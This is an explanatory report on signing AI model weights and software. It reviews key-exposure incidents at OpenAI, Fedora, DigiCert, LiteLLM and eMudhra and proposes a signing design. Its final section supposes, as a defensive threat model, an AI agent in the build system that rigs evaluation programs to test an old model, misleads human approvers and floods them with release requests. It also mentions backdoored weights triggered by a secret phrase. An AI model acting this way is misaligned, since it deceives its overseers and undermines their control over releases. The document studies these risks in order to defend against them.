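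Sentry's method of signing is harder to recommend because it copies the private key into GPU memory and signs there, which exposes the key to anything that can read that memory. A publisher could instead hash on the GPU and send the short final digest to a hardware key store for signing, since signing a digest takes little computation.

The delay matters more the more often a model loads. A server that restarts once a day would spend 200 seconds on hashing, or about 0.2% of the day. A company that starts extra servers whenever demand rises would find a 200-second wait each time much harder to accept, and might turn the check off.

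### Who signs and who checks in 2026

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its catalogue of AI software, since March 2025. Signed models have a badge on their web pages. One signed model is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users check its signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, but users still have to trust that NVIDIA started from Meta's genuine weights.

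According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, NIM, the company's packaged software for running models, compares checksums automatically, but the user has to verify the signature separately. To do this, the user finds the model's version in a settings file, downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs the OMS program. This checks the new download, which may not be the copy that NIM is running. The certificate also comes from NVIDIA's website, so a careful user would keep a trusted copy instead of downloading it again for each check.

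Signing and verifying a model takes less effort from the user on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Maruseac says that Kaggle's upload program calls the OMS library to make a signature, which Kaggle's servers then verify. He doesn't say how many models have signatures. A signature made at upload can't reveal tampering that happened between training and upload.

Hugging Face matters more for open models, and progress there is less clear. In April 2025, Red Hat said it hoped for integration with Hugging Face. In July 2026, Maruseac named only NVIDIA and Kaggle as examples of adoption and said the group still had to persuade other model hubs. A developer can publish a signature without the hub's help by uploading `model.sig` with the other files, but users then have to know that the signature exists, find out which key or identity to expect, and run the check themselves.

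Nobody seems to have published a count of how many leading open-weight developers sign their checkpoints. Liu and Tsai's survey is the closest, but it measured whether outsiders could recreate quantised files and didn't count signatures. Until someone publishes a count, users have to check each release for a signature.

Commercial support is also at an early stage. Red Hat's *Release Notes* for version 1.3.2 of its signing product list model signing as a "Technology Preview", its term for a feature that isn't ready for full support. NVIDIA has begun using OMS to sign skills, which are directories of instructions and scripts for AI agents, as described in its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*. The format needed little change because it treats a model as a collection of files.

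Most people would benefit from signatures only if their usual software checked them automatically. Google (2023) proposed that machine-learning frameworks should sign models when saving them and verify them when loading. Nearly three years later, Maruseac still described such checks in PyTorch and JAX, two of the main frameworks, as a future possibility. He also listed Ollama, a popular program that downloads and runs models on personal computers, among the tools that still needed the feature.

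## What have recent exposures of signing keys shown?

Few people check signatures on model checkpoints yet, so most of the evidence about how signing fails comes from apps, software packages and certificates. A key is exposed if an attacker could have reached it, even if nobody stole or misused it. A publisher can often establish exposure within days but may never know for certain whether somebody copied the key.

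### A signing key inside a build job

On 31 March 2026, an attacker compromised Axios, a widely used programming library. One of OpenAI's GitHub workflows downloaded the malicious version and ran it. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), this workflow helped sign the company's Mac apps, including ChatGPT Desktop and Codex. It had access to the signing certificate and to the material needed for notarisation, a check that Apple carries out on Mac software. (Developers often say "certificate" when they mean the certificate and its private key, which they tend to store together. A thief needs the private key.)

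OpenAI concluded that the malicious code probably hadn't sent the key out, based on when the code ran, when the job received the certificate, and the order of the job's steps. If the code had finished before the key arrived, for example, it would have found nothing to copy. OpenAI was judging its own systems, with help from an outside forensic firm. It treated the key as compromised anyway, released new versions of its Mac apps under a new certificate, and scheduled full revocation of the old one for 8 May, 38 days after the exposure.

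OpenAI traced the problem to two settings. The workflow used a floating tag, a label that can later point to different code, instead of one exact version. It also set no minimum age for new packages, so it would install one published minutes earlier. Correcting these settings makes a repeat less likely, but running outside code in the same job as a signing key is still risky. It would be safer to build the app in one job and sign it in another that installs nothing. Even then, a malicious library could alter the app during the build, before signing. OpenAI therefore checked its published software for unauthorised changes and reported finding none.

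### Why OpenAI delayed revocation

OpenAI gave users about a month to update instead of revoking the certificate at once. Immediate revocation might have led macOS to block new downloads and first launches of genuine apps signed with it. The delay would have been reckless if a fake app had needed only a signature from the old key, but macOS also checks for notarisation. To notarise an app, a developer signs it and sends it to Apple, which scans it for malware and records its approval. By default, a Mac won't open a downloaded app without this approval.

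OpenAI worked with Apple to stop any new notarisation under the old certificate. Until 8 May, the result for an app signed with the old key depended on whether Apple had already approved it:

| App signed with the old key | Before revocation | After revocation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine app that Apple had approved | Opens | macOS blocks new downloads and launches |
| Fake app signed after the notarisation block | macOS blocks it unless the user overrides the warning | macOS blocks it |
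| Fake app that Apple approved before the block | Opens | macOS blocks it |

The last row shows the main gap, because the stolen material could have included what a thief needed to get Apple's approval. OpenAI reviewed every notarisation under the certificate and found only the ones it expected. This was better evidence than its own signing logs, because a thief with a copy of the key can't get an app notarised without contacting Apple.

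Notarisation thus let a third party refuse apps signed with a stolen key. It didn't protect users who overrode the warning, and a fake installer could include instructions for doing so. OpenAI reported no misuse and said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any. The delay was probably reasonable because theft seemed unlikely, but it would have been much harder to justify if someone had already found malware signed with the key.

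### Signing keys in source repositories

On 11 May, three days after that revocation date, attackers published the malicious TanStack packages through the project's own release workflow. The malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that source repositories the employees could access contained signing certificates for the company's products. It lists keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as affected.

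The malware copied a limited amount of credential material from the repositories. OpenAI doesn't say whether this included the signing keys, and describes replacing them as a precaution. It found no misuse of the affected credentials and no malware signed with its certificates. The Record's *OpenAI asks macOS users to update after TanStack npm supply chain attack* says the attack "corrupted the signing keys", which goes further than OpenAI's account. The evidence suggests that the keys were exposed and possibly stolen, but no misuse has been reported.

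OpenAI blocked new notarisations again and delayed revocation of the macOS certificate until 12 June, 32 days after the TanStack attack. Its reasons were the same as in April. Windows and iOS users didn't have to do anything. OpenAI describes no Windows check equivalent to notarisation, so a thief with the Windows key might have faced fewer obstacles while the company changed certificates.

A source repository is a poor place for a signing key because developers routinely copy whole repositories, including any keys in them, to their own machines. Deleting the key file from the latest version doesn't remove it from the repository's history or from existing copies. Intruders also take repositories in bulk. The Record reported that after the same TanStack campaign, a group called TeamPCP offered internal repositories from the AI company Mistral for sale. Mistral said that the attackers had reached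 only certain non-core repositories.

After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun to require a minimum age for new packages, but the two infected devices didn't have the settings yet. OpenAI says the settings would have prevented the download. Moving the keys into hardware or onto a signing server would have been a stronger measure, because it wouldn't have depended on updating every employee's laptop in time.

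The Mac certificate exposed in May appears to have been the one OpenAI introduced after the Axios attack, based on the version numbers in its two notices. Codex CLI 0.119.0 was the first version signed with the April replacement, and 0.130.0 was the last signed with the certificate that OpenAI withdrew in June. Replacing a key gives little protection if the publisher stores the new one somewhere just as easy to reach. The two replacements gave Mac users two update deadlines in five weeks.

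### The trap on Fedora's signing machine

The Fedora intruder of August 2008 had to get past a passphrase. *An update on the Fedora August 2008 intrusion* (Frields, 2009), the project's final account, reports that the intruder copied an administrator's remote-login key, which had no passphrase, from a computer outside Fedora. The intruder also appears to have obtained the administrator's password, and used both to get into Fedora's systems.

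One of those systems was a machine used to sign packages. The package-signing key was encrypted, and Frields (2008), in *Infrastructure report, 2008-08-22 UTC 1200*, told users that no Fedora server stored its passphrase. So the intruder built altered versions of `openssh` and `rpm`, the tool staff used to sign packages, to try to capture the passphrase as someone typed it.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
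| --- | --- |
| 12 August, 01:00 | An administrator signs packages for the last time before the attack |
| 07:49 | The intruder begins to prepare the altered `openssh` |
| 08:10 | The intruder installs it |
| 22:31 | The intruder installs the altered `rpm` |
| 22:51 | A scheduled job fails and alerts the administrators |
| 22:53 | They notice that `rpm` has changed |
| 13 August, 04:46 | They cut the machine off from the network |

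The altered `rpm` had been in place for about 20 minutes when the alert arrived, and nobody used it to sign anything before the administrators found it. Fedora therefore believed that the intruder never got the passphrase. An LWN reader called the detection a fluke, which seems fair, since the alert came from a routine job rather than an intrusion detection system. If a program had been signing packages automatically every few minutes, as Robosignatory does now, the altered `rpm` would probably have captured the passphrase.

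Fedora had no definite evidence that anyone had stolen the key, but decided within ten days to replace it. Frields explained that outside mirrors distribute Fedora's packages, so Fedora couldn't protect users just by checking its own servers. After the first week's emergency work, Fedora took about three weeks to restore all the systems. It also began requiring administrators to protect their remote-login keys with passphrases.

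An isolated signing server would have kept the encrypted key off the machine the intruder controlled. With Sigul, which Trmač proposed that October, the same trap on a signer's computer could have let the intruder misuse the key but not steal it.

### Valid signatures without a stolen key

In Red Hat's own intrusion that month, the intruder misused its signing key to get a small number of OpenSSH packages signed for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, according to Computerworld. Dulaunoy (2008) argued on Fedora's mailing list, in *Infrastructure report, 2008-08-22 UTC 1200*, that this contradicted Fedora's claim that the intruder had not captured its passphrase. But Fedora and Red Hat used different keys, as Frields had pointed out, so the misuse of Red Hat's key didn't show that Fedora's was compromised. Red Hat issued its warning mainly for people who got its packages outside its official channels.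 Keeping the key in hardware couldn't prevent an intruder from getting packages signed, so Red Hat also needed to check that each package came from an approved build.

In April 2026, attackers found another way to get valid signatures, by breaking into DigiCert, a large certification authority. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* quotes the company's incident report on how the attackers got in. Someone used the customer chat to send DigiCert's support staff a ZIP file that supposedly contained a screenshot. It actually contained a malicious program in the Windows screensaver format, which infected two support computers.

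DigiCert's support staff could view a customer's account as the customer saw it. They couldn't place orders or manage users from this view, but they could see initialisation codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. Anyone with such a code and the matching order could collect the certificate. The attackers collected extended validation certificates, which DigiCert had approved after strict identity checks on the real customers.

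The rule that these keys must be in certified hardware doesn't solve this problem, because someone who can collect a certificate in another company's name can presumably also supply a suitable device for the key. The customers couldn't have prevented the attack even by protecting all their existing keys perfectly.

DigiCert found the first infected computer within a day, but according to SecurityWeek it didn't find the second until 14 April, 12 days after the attack began. The second computer's security software was missing or not working properly. A security researcher who reported misused certificates helped DigiCert find the infection, and the company called itself "lucky".

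DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and tied 27 of them to the attackers. Outsiders had reported 11 of the 27 because the certificates had been used to sign malware, and DigiCert found the other 16 itself. Some of the 27 had been used to sign Zhong Stealer, a family of malware. DigiCert revoked the remaining 33 because it couldn't confirm that the customers controlled them.

DigiCert says it revoked each certificate within 24 hours of identifying it. The last revocation came on 17 April, 15 days after the attack, according to VPN Central's *DigiCert breach exposed EV code signing certificates*. Botcrawl's *DigiCert Revokes 60 Code Signing Certificates After Support Malware Incident* reports that each revocation applied from the date of issue. This was right for the attackers' certificates, which had no earlier legitimate signatures to preserve. Any customer who had already signed software with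 one of the other 33 certificates would have had to sign it again.

DigiCert then hid the codes from support staff, on screen and in the programming interface behind it. This would have stopped the method used in April, and it barely hinders support staff, who can help with an order without seeing the code that completes it. A public log of code-signing certificates might have helped less than expected, because the customers were waiting for certificates in their own names and might not have found an entry for one suspicious.

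### A release with two approvals

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs use many language models through one interface. On 21 October 2026, attackers published a malicious version of its Python package that stole credentials and installed a back door. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes LiteLLM's account, which traces the attack to a mistake made nearly five months earlier.

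On 27 May, someone accidentally put the master key for LiteLLM's agent platform into a public repository. The key gave access to the platform and was not a signing key. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the change and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's organisation. Agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it was "not scoped down", so it gave the attacker control of every repository. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers.

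LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account to approve it from a physical device in the office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to release fixes faster, so any two engineers could release software, with one starting the release and the other approving it. The attacker redirected the release process to a lookalike repository, started the release with one stolen token, and approved it with the other.

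Requiring two approvals is useful only if an attacker can't get both in the same way. The original rule required access to one particular device, while the relaxed rule required two tokens that the attacker could steal remotely through the same access. A publisher that needs to release more often should add approval devices or people who can use them, rather than replace the device with another password or token.

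PyPI received the malicious version at about 11:40 UTC. The attacker deleted the records of the release jobs within 15 minutes, which is another reason to copy logs to a system that the release job's administrators can't alter. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, about an hour and 45 minutes after receiving it. Malicious container images remained available until 14:20.

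LiteLLM could have prevented the attack by revoking the leaked key in May. Overwriting the public file was useful, but it couldn't remove copies others had already made. If the agents' token had been limited to proposing changes, the attacker also couldn't have used it to make a release, even after breaking into the platform.

### Eight keys that anyone could work out

Anyone could have obtained eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certification authority, without breaking into its systems. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026) explains that each key should have been a random number more than 100 digits long, but all eight were below 256, and one was 4.

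In these key pairs, as in Ed25519, the public key is a point A = sB, where s is the private number. If s is below 256, a laptop can find it by calculating B, 2B, 3B and so on until the result matches A.

The keys belonged to intermediate authorities, whose certificates link a trusted root to a publisher's or website's own certificate. Six could issue certificates for websites and two for code signing. Microsoft trusted the two code-signing authorities, according to Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust*. Anyone who worked out either of their keys could therefore have issued themselves a code-signing certificate in another publisher's name.

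The mistake happened at a key ceremony on 30 April 2025. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that eMudhra had generated keys in one manufacturer's HSMs and wanted to move them to another's. Staff wrote their own script for the transfer and switched off the first device's certified operating mode. One line of the script kept only the first byte of each private number for this type of key, and the new HSMs stored the shortened keys. Staff later chose these keys for the certificates because their labels resembled those of the good keys.

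eMudhra could have found the problem by comparing the public key in each new certificate with the one that the first HSM had generated, since the two would have differed. A test signature wouldn't have revealed it, because a weak key can still make valid signatures. iTnews quotes eMudhra's admission that the ceremony didn't include a comparison of public keys or a test of the keys' strength, and two rounds of audits missed the error. Generating new keys in the second set of HSMs, instead of moving the old ones, would have been safer still.

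A researcher known as Wayne found the weak keys on 17 October 2026, nearly 18 months after the ceremony, while checking a public database of certificates. He signed a message with each key to prove he had it. Chrome blocked the keys 100 minutes after receiving the report, and Firefox did so in just under three hours, according to OKDiario's *La clave secreta era el número 4* (2026). eMudhra revoked the certificates the next day, and Apple and Microsoft had blocked them by 20 October.

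Other software took longer to protect. The Go programming language project released versions 1.27.3 and 1.26.10 on 20 October with a list of the eight keys to refuse. Checkmarx's *Eight Compromised Certificate Authority Keys Have Put The Internet At Risk* (2026) says that the maintainers gave little public explanation, but Mint's *Google, Apple and Mozilla block 8 eMudhra certificates over weak keys* (2026) confirms that these were eMudhra's keys. A Go program normally contains its own copy of the code that checks certificates, so developers had to rebuild and redistribute programs built with older versions of Go to add the list.

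On Macs, the download tool `curl` still accepted the certificates after Safari began rejecting them. iTnews' *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers* explains that `curl` used a separate file of trusted roots and didn't check for revocation. A publisher that revokes a signing certificate can't assume that all the software on a user's computer will reject it.

There is no confirmed misuse of the eight keys. Public logs showed no false website certificates, but many programs other than browsers accept certificates that aren't in those logs. The logs also don't cover code signing in the same way, so the lack of suspicious entries is only weak evidence that the two code-signing keys weren't misused.

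In November, eMudhra withdrew its assurance that its other keys from the ceremony were safe. During the move, the script had placed their secret parts in an ordinary computer's memory, outside the HSMs' protection. The company revoked eight more intermediate authorities and decided to leave the public website-certificate business.

### The cases compared

| Case | Where the key or credential was, and what could reach it | What the attacker obtained | How people found out | Time to respond | What would have helped |
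| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fedora, 2008 | Signing machine; an intruder with an administrator's login | Access to the machine, but probably not the passphrase | A scheduled job failed | Decision to replace the key within 10 days | An isolated signing server |
| Red Hat, 2008 | Signing system; an intruder on Red Hat's network | Signatures on a few malicious packages | Red Hat detected the intrusion | Public warning by 22 August | Checking requests against approved builds |
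| OpenAI, March 2026 | macOS signing workflow; any library the workflow ran | Probably not the key; no reported misuse | OpenAI investigated after the Axios attack | Revocation set for 38 days after exposure | A separate signing job without outside code |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Source repositories; two infected employee devices | Some credentials; OpenAI doesn't say whether they included signing keys; no reported misuse | OpenAI detected malicious activity | macOS revocation set for 32 days after the TanStack attack | Keys in hardware or on a signing server |
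| DigiCert, April 2026 | Codes for collecting certificates; support computers | Valid certificates, some used to sign malware | Internal checks and outside reports | Last revocation after 15 days | Hiding the codes from support staff |
| eMudhra, October 2026 | Private keys that anyone could calculate from public certificates | Unknown; no confirmed misuse | An outside researcher checked the certificates | Chrome blocked them in 100 minutes; other software took days or weeks | Comparing each certified key with the original |
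| LiteLLM, October 2026 | GitHub tokens; an agent platform with a leaked master key | Control of the release process and a malicious release | An outside researcher reported it | PyPI quarantine after about 1 hour 45 minutes | Revoking the leaked key and keeping the device-based approval |

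## How could an AI developer arrange its own signing?

A single key and approval rule can't suit every file an AI developer signs, because the files differ in how often the developer makes them and how much harm a bad one could do. A training run may save a checkpoint every half hour, for use only inside the company. The same company may publish weights twice a month, and outsiders may run them for years.

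Published guidance covers only parts of this problem, so much of the design below is a proposal. The parts credited to a standards body, company or researcher are documented, and the rest is inference. Nobody has tested the whole design.

### What guidance and developers say

NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommends protecting weights in proportion to the risk. Its examples include hashes, digital signatures, approval by several people and machines cut off from networks. It also recommends supplying hashes or signatures with a model and signing later changes to it. It doesn't cover deployment, so it doesn't explain how the servers that run a finished model should check what they load.

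CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. OpenSSF likewise advises signing during training. It recommends verifying the model when uploading it to a hub, when selecting it for an application, and before using it to make another model.

RAND, a US research organisation, has concentrated on keeping weights secret. In a 2024 report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for AI developers. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encryption, access controls and version monitoring for deployed weights. Signatures complement these measures by revealing whether somebody has replaced the weights.

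*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of the five levels, goes further. It asks developers to require two people for sensitive operations, especially those involving protected models or the keys that protect them, and to allow only tested and signed code to run on machines with direct access to the weights. The draft is meant to help laboratories reach this level by 2028 or 2029, so it doesn't describe current practice. It thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI but says they don't necessarily endorse it.

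Developers' own statements give less detail. NVIDIA says it has built signing into its publishing process. Anthropic said in 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to model weights, which controls access rather than signing. Neither statement covers signing checkpoints during training, and it is unclear which leading laboratories do this or how they protect the keys. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, could give only an estimate, apparently of laboratories' overall security level, because it was "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

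### A key for each kind of file

The proposed design gives each kind of file its own key, signer and approval rule. A release candidate is a version that the developer will publish if it passes evaluation.

| What the developer signs | What requests the signature | Approval | Where the key is | What accepts the signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training checkpoints | The program that saves them | Automatic, up to a limit | Signing server | Internal training and conversion machines |
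| Release candidates | A conversion job | Automatic, if a repeat conversion matches | Signing server | Evaluation machines |
| Published or deployed weights | A release engineer | Two people | HSM | Users and production inference machines |
| Inference containers | The build system | One reviewer, plus a matching rebuild | HSM | Production inference machines |
| Packages | A release job | One person, using a separate device | HSM, or a short-lived key | Users' package installers |
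| Desktop apps | A signing job that runs no outside code | Two people | HSM | Users' operating systems |

Separate keys limit the damage from the riskiest jobs. A container build, for example, usually downloads outside libraries, and a malicious library shouldn't be able to sign weights. For a similar reason, thebeanogamer was uneasy about using one key to sign all of Fedora's container images in a discussion of those images. A developer of Podman, a program that runs containers, suggested in reply that the build system sign each new image with a testing key, and that a later publishing step replace the test signature with a production one. The first three rows of the table apply the same idea to models.

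The machines in the last column have to enforce the separation. Otherwise, a production server would load an unfinished checkpoint just as it would an approved release. A developer that keeps its weights private also needs the release key, because its inference machines have to tell approved weights from everything else in storage.

### 48 signatures a day and two releases a month

Signing a checkpoint every 30 minutes means 48 signatures a day. If two people each spent a minute approving every one, they would each spend 48 minutes a day on it, at all hours, looking at digests from which they could learn very little. It is more sensible to sign checkpoints automatically with a key that only internal machines accept.

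The regular schedule makes misuse easier to detect. The signing server could refuse more than three requests an hour from one training run, and alert someone if two arrived within 20 minutes. An attacker who stayed within the hourly limit could get at most 24 extra signatures a day. But these limits wouldn't catch an attacker who replaced a genuine checkpoint and kept to the schedule.

Each signed manifest should also include the name of the training run and the step number. Suppose a run crashes at step 90,000 and somebody substitutes the checkpoint from step 60,000. The older checkpoint has a genuine signature, so the training program can detect the substitution only by comparing the manifest's step number with the expected one. Using a new key for each run would also prevent a thief who has an old run's key from signing checkpoints for a new run.

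Two releases a month are few enough for people to examine properly. If two approvers each spend an hour on each release, the total is four hours a month. The release key should be in an HSM, and no automatic job should be able to use it alone.

### One release, from training to publication

Suppose the developer has finished training a 140 GB model. Alice runs the release, and Bob works in the evaluation team.

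1. The program that saves the final checkpoint computes a digest of each file as it writes it. It sends the manifest to the signing server, which signs it with the checkpoint key. The digest of the manifest, C, identifies the whole checkpoint. CoSAI also suggests using one digest to refer to a model across different documents.
2. A conversion job verifies C and writes the model in its release format. This changes the bytes, so the new manifest has a different digest, R. A separate clean machine repeats the conversion. If it also gets R, the signing server signs the candidate, together with a statement that R came from C.
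3. The evaluation machines load the candidate, compute R from the bytes they load, and sign the test results together with R. CoSAI describes signed claims of this kind, such as a model's score on a particular test.
4. Alice requests a signature on R as version 2.0. Bob recomputes R from the stored files, on a machine that the build system can't alter, and checks that the evaluation results name the same digest. Each approves with a separate hardware device.
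5. The signing server checks the request and has the HSM sign the manifest. It sends a log entry to another computer and waits for confirmation before it releases the signature.
6. The developer adds the release to a public log and uploads the weights and signature to a model hub. A colleague then downloads them from outside the company and verifies them as a user would.

The team has to evaluate the converted files. If it evaluates the original checkpoint instead, the results will be for C, and the approvers will have no direct evidence about R. Each quantised version also needs its own evaluation, though a shorter one may be enough.

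Software should compare the digests, because people tend to look at only the first few characters. Eight hexadecimal characters have about 4.3 billion possible values. An attacker could keep changing an unimportant line in the README until the first eight characters of the manifest's digest matched the expected ones. At 10 million attempts a second, this would take about seven minutes on average, whereas matching all 64 characters is infeasible.

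Before it uses the release key, the signing server checks that:

- the approvals come from two different people on its list, and name the same digest, model and version
- the candidate's signature is valid, and the signed evaluation results name R
- the version number is higher than that of the previous release
- the manifest lists only permitted types of file.

CoSAI gives a similar example of the last rule for users, who might refuse models in pickle format because loading them can run code.

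These checks address a weakness in Fedora's current arrangement. According to thebeanogamer, Robosignatory signs a file because it came from a trusted place and a message requested the signature. Nothing verifies that the build system made the file, so somebody could have put it in the output folder. In the proposed design, the signing server requires signed evidence from each earlier step.

Entries in a public log also need to make sense to readers. The Podman developer objected that an entry in Rekor, Sigstore's public log, doesn't even reveal the name of a signed container image. An AI developer could publish its own list with each release's name, version, date and digest. If it made only two releases a month, an unexpected third would stand out. Staff should also compare the list with the HSM's log and explain any difference, such as 25 signatures in the log but only 24 releases on the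 list.

### How inference machines refuse unsigned weights

Signing a release achieves little if inference machines load weights from storage without checking the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines this problem in KServe, an open-source system that runs models on clusters of machines. KServe commonly uses a small program to download the weights when a server starts. Existing tools can check the signature on a container image before the container starts, but they don't check weights downloaded later from ordinary storage.

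Kliukovkin proposes that the download program check the weights against an expected digest, a signature from a permitted signer, or both. In enforcing mode, the server doesn't start if the signature is missing, the digest is wrong or the checking program crashes. It has to be this strict because an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature. The same attacker could stop new servers from starting by damaging the files, a risk Kliukovkin accepts. A warning mode lets the server start anyway. He considers this mode useful for a limited time while an organisation introduces signing, but not as a security control. KServe's community was still reviewing his proposal in July 2026.

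A server that checks only who signed the weights would accept an old version, or a different model from the same signer. Kliukovkin's design also checks the model's name and, where available, its version, but leaves open how to ensure the version is current. A developer could add a short signed list of the digests that production machines may load, with an expiry date as in TUF. If version 2.0 were faulty, two people could sign a new list that restored version 1.9.

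A server can hash files as it downloads them with very little delay. In Kliukovkin's tests, downloading 140 GB took about 37 minutes. Computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, while reading the files again afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes. He used one machine with a fairly slow disk and didn't measure the signature check itself, but the result strongly favours hashing during the download.

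KServe wouldn't repeat this check if only the model server restarted, so a check inside the loading program would also help. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a PyTorch loader that raises an error when verification fails. Its sample code appears to check the file and then reopen it for loading, so the file could be changed in the short time between the two steps.

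Inference machines need only public keys and signed lists to make these checks. If the signing server breaks down, existing releases can keep running until the list expires, so the expiry period should allow time for repairs.

People who use a model through a website or programming interface can't make these checks because they never receive the weights. In 2024, Apple partly addressed this problem for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices. It said it would record the servers' software in a public log, and that devices would send data only to servers that could prove they were running software from the log. An AI developer could similarly log the digests of its deployed weights. Outsiders could then notice an unannounced change of model, if they trusted the server's hardware to report what it had loaded.

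### A hijacked job, a dishonest employee and a breached hub

An attacker who hijacks the program that saves checkpoints can get an altered checkpoint signed. Production machines will reject it because they don't accept the checkpoint key. But if nobody notices the change, the altered checkpoint may go through conversion, evaluation and approval like any other. Every digest will match, because the attacker made the change before anyone computed the first one. Evaluation is then the main defence, and it could miss a back door that responds only to a secret phrase. NIST recommends continuously monitoring training activity and changes to stored models, which might reveal the break-in.

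Hijacking the container build may be just as harmful. The container includes the code that runs the model, so a malicious one could change the model's answers even when the weights are genuine. The proposed design therefore requires a review and an independent rebuild for containers too.

Suppose instead that Alice is dishonest and replaces the weights after evaluation. The digest that Bob computes won't match the one in the evaluation results, and Alice can't supply both approvals herself. She could get around this if she could also add an imaginary colleague to the list of approvers, so changes to that list should need two people as well. Alice and Bob could publish altered weights together if they could also obtain or forge the signed evidence from the earlier steps. For operations on weights, Thiergart and colleagues require at least one of the two people to come from the most thoroughly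 vetted group of staff. NIST suggests that developers consider preventing all human access to weights. Alice would then have to make any change through a program that could record it.

A breached model hub can replace the published weights but can't sign the replacement with the developer's key. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model is true only for users who verify the signature themselves. Sigstore also lets users rely on the hub's check, and a breached hub could display a badge that marks malicious weights as verified. It could also remove the signature or offer an old release. Users should get the public key and the current version number from the developer, and refuse a model whose signature is missing. The developer's own production machines shouldn't download weights from the hub.

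### An AI agent with access to the build system

AI developers increasingly let AI agents write and run code, so an agent may have access to the machines that prepare a release. It could cause harm because an attacker has manipulated it or because its training has gone wrong. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider threat, though their first draft has no measures specific to it. They require AI models to run experiments in confined environments, away from the machines with direct access to protected weights. They also require code to pass testing and be signed before it can run on those machines.

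In the proposed design, an agent has its own account and may request signatures on checkpoints and release candidates, but it can't approve a release. Approval requires a physical device that the agent can't operate. In related advice, NIST suggests that developers consider checking that no AI model makes significant security decisions without a human.

A second AI agent is a poor substitute for a second person. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a particular kind of tampering 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 1% of the time. But two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the chance that both miss the tampering could be close to 10%. Someone who has found a way to manipulate one copy can probably manipulate the other too.

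Human approval can also fail if the agent controls what the approvers see. An agent that maintains the evaluation program could make it test last month's model and attach the results to R. Bob would find that the digests matched and approve a model that nobody had tested. To prevent this, a person should review every change to the conversion and evaluation programs, and the key that signs evaluation results should be on a machine the agent can't reach. The approvers should also read the signed results rather than the agent's summary of them.

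An agent could also wear the approvers down by submitting dozens of release requests, each with a plausible explanation. To prevent this, the developer could set the signing server to accept at most four requests a month unless a senior manager raises the limit. That would allow two planned releases and two urgent corrections, and give the approvers time to examine each request.
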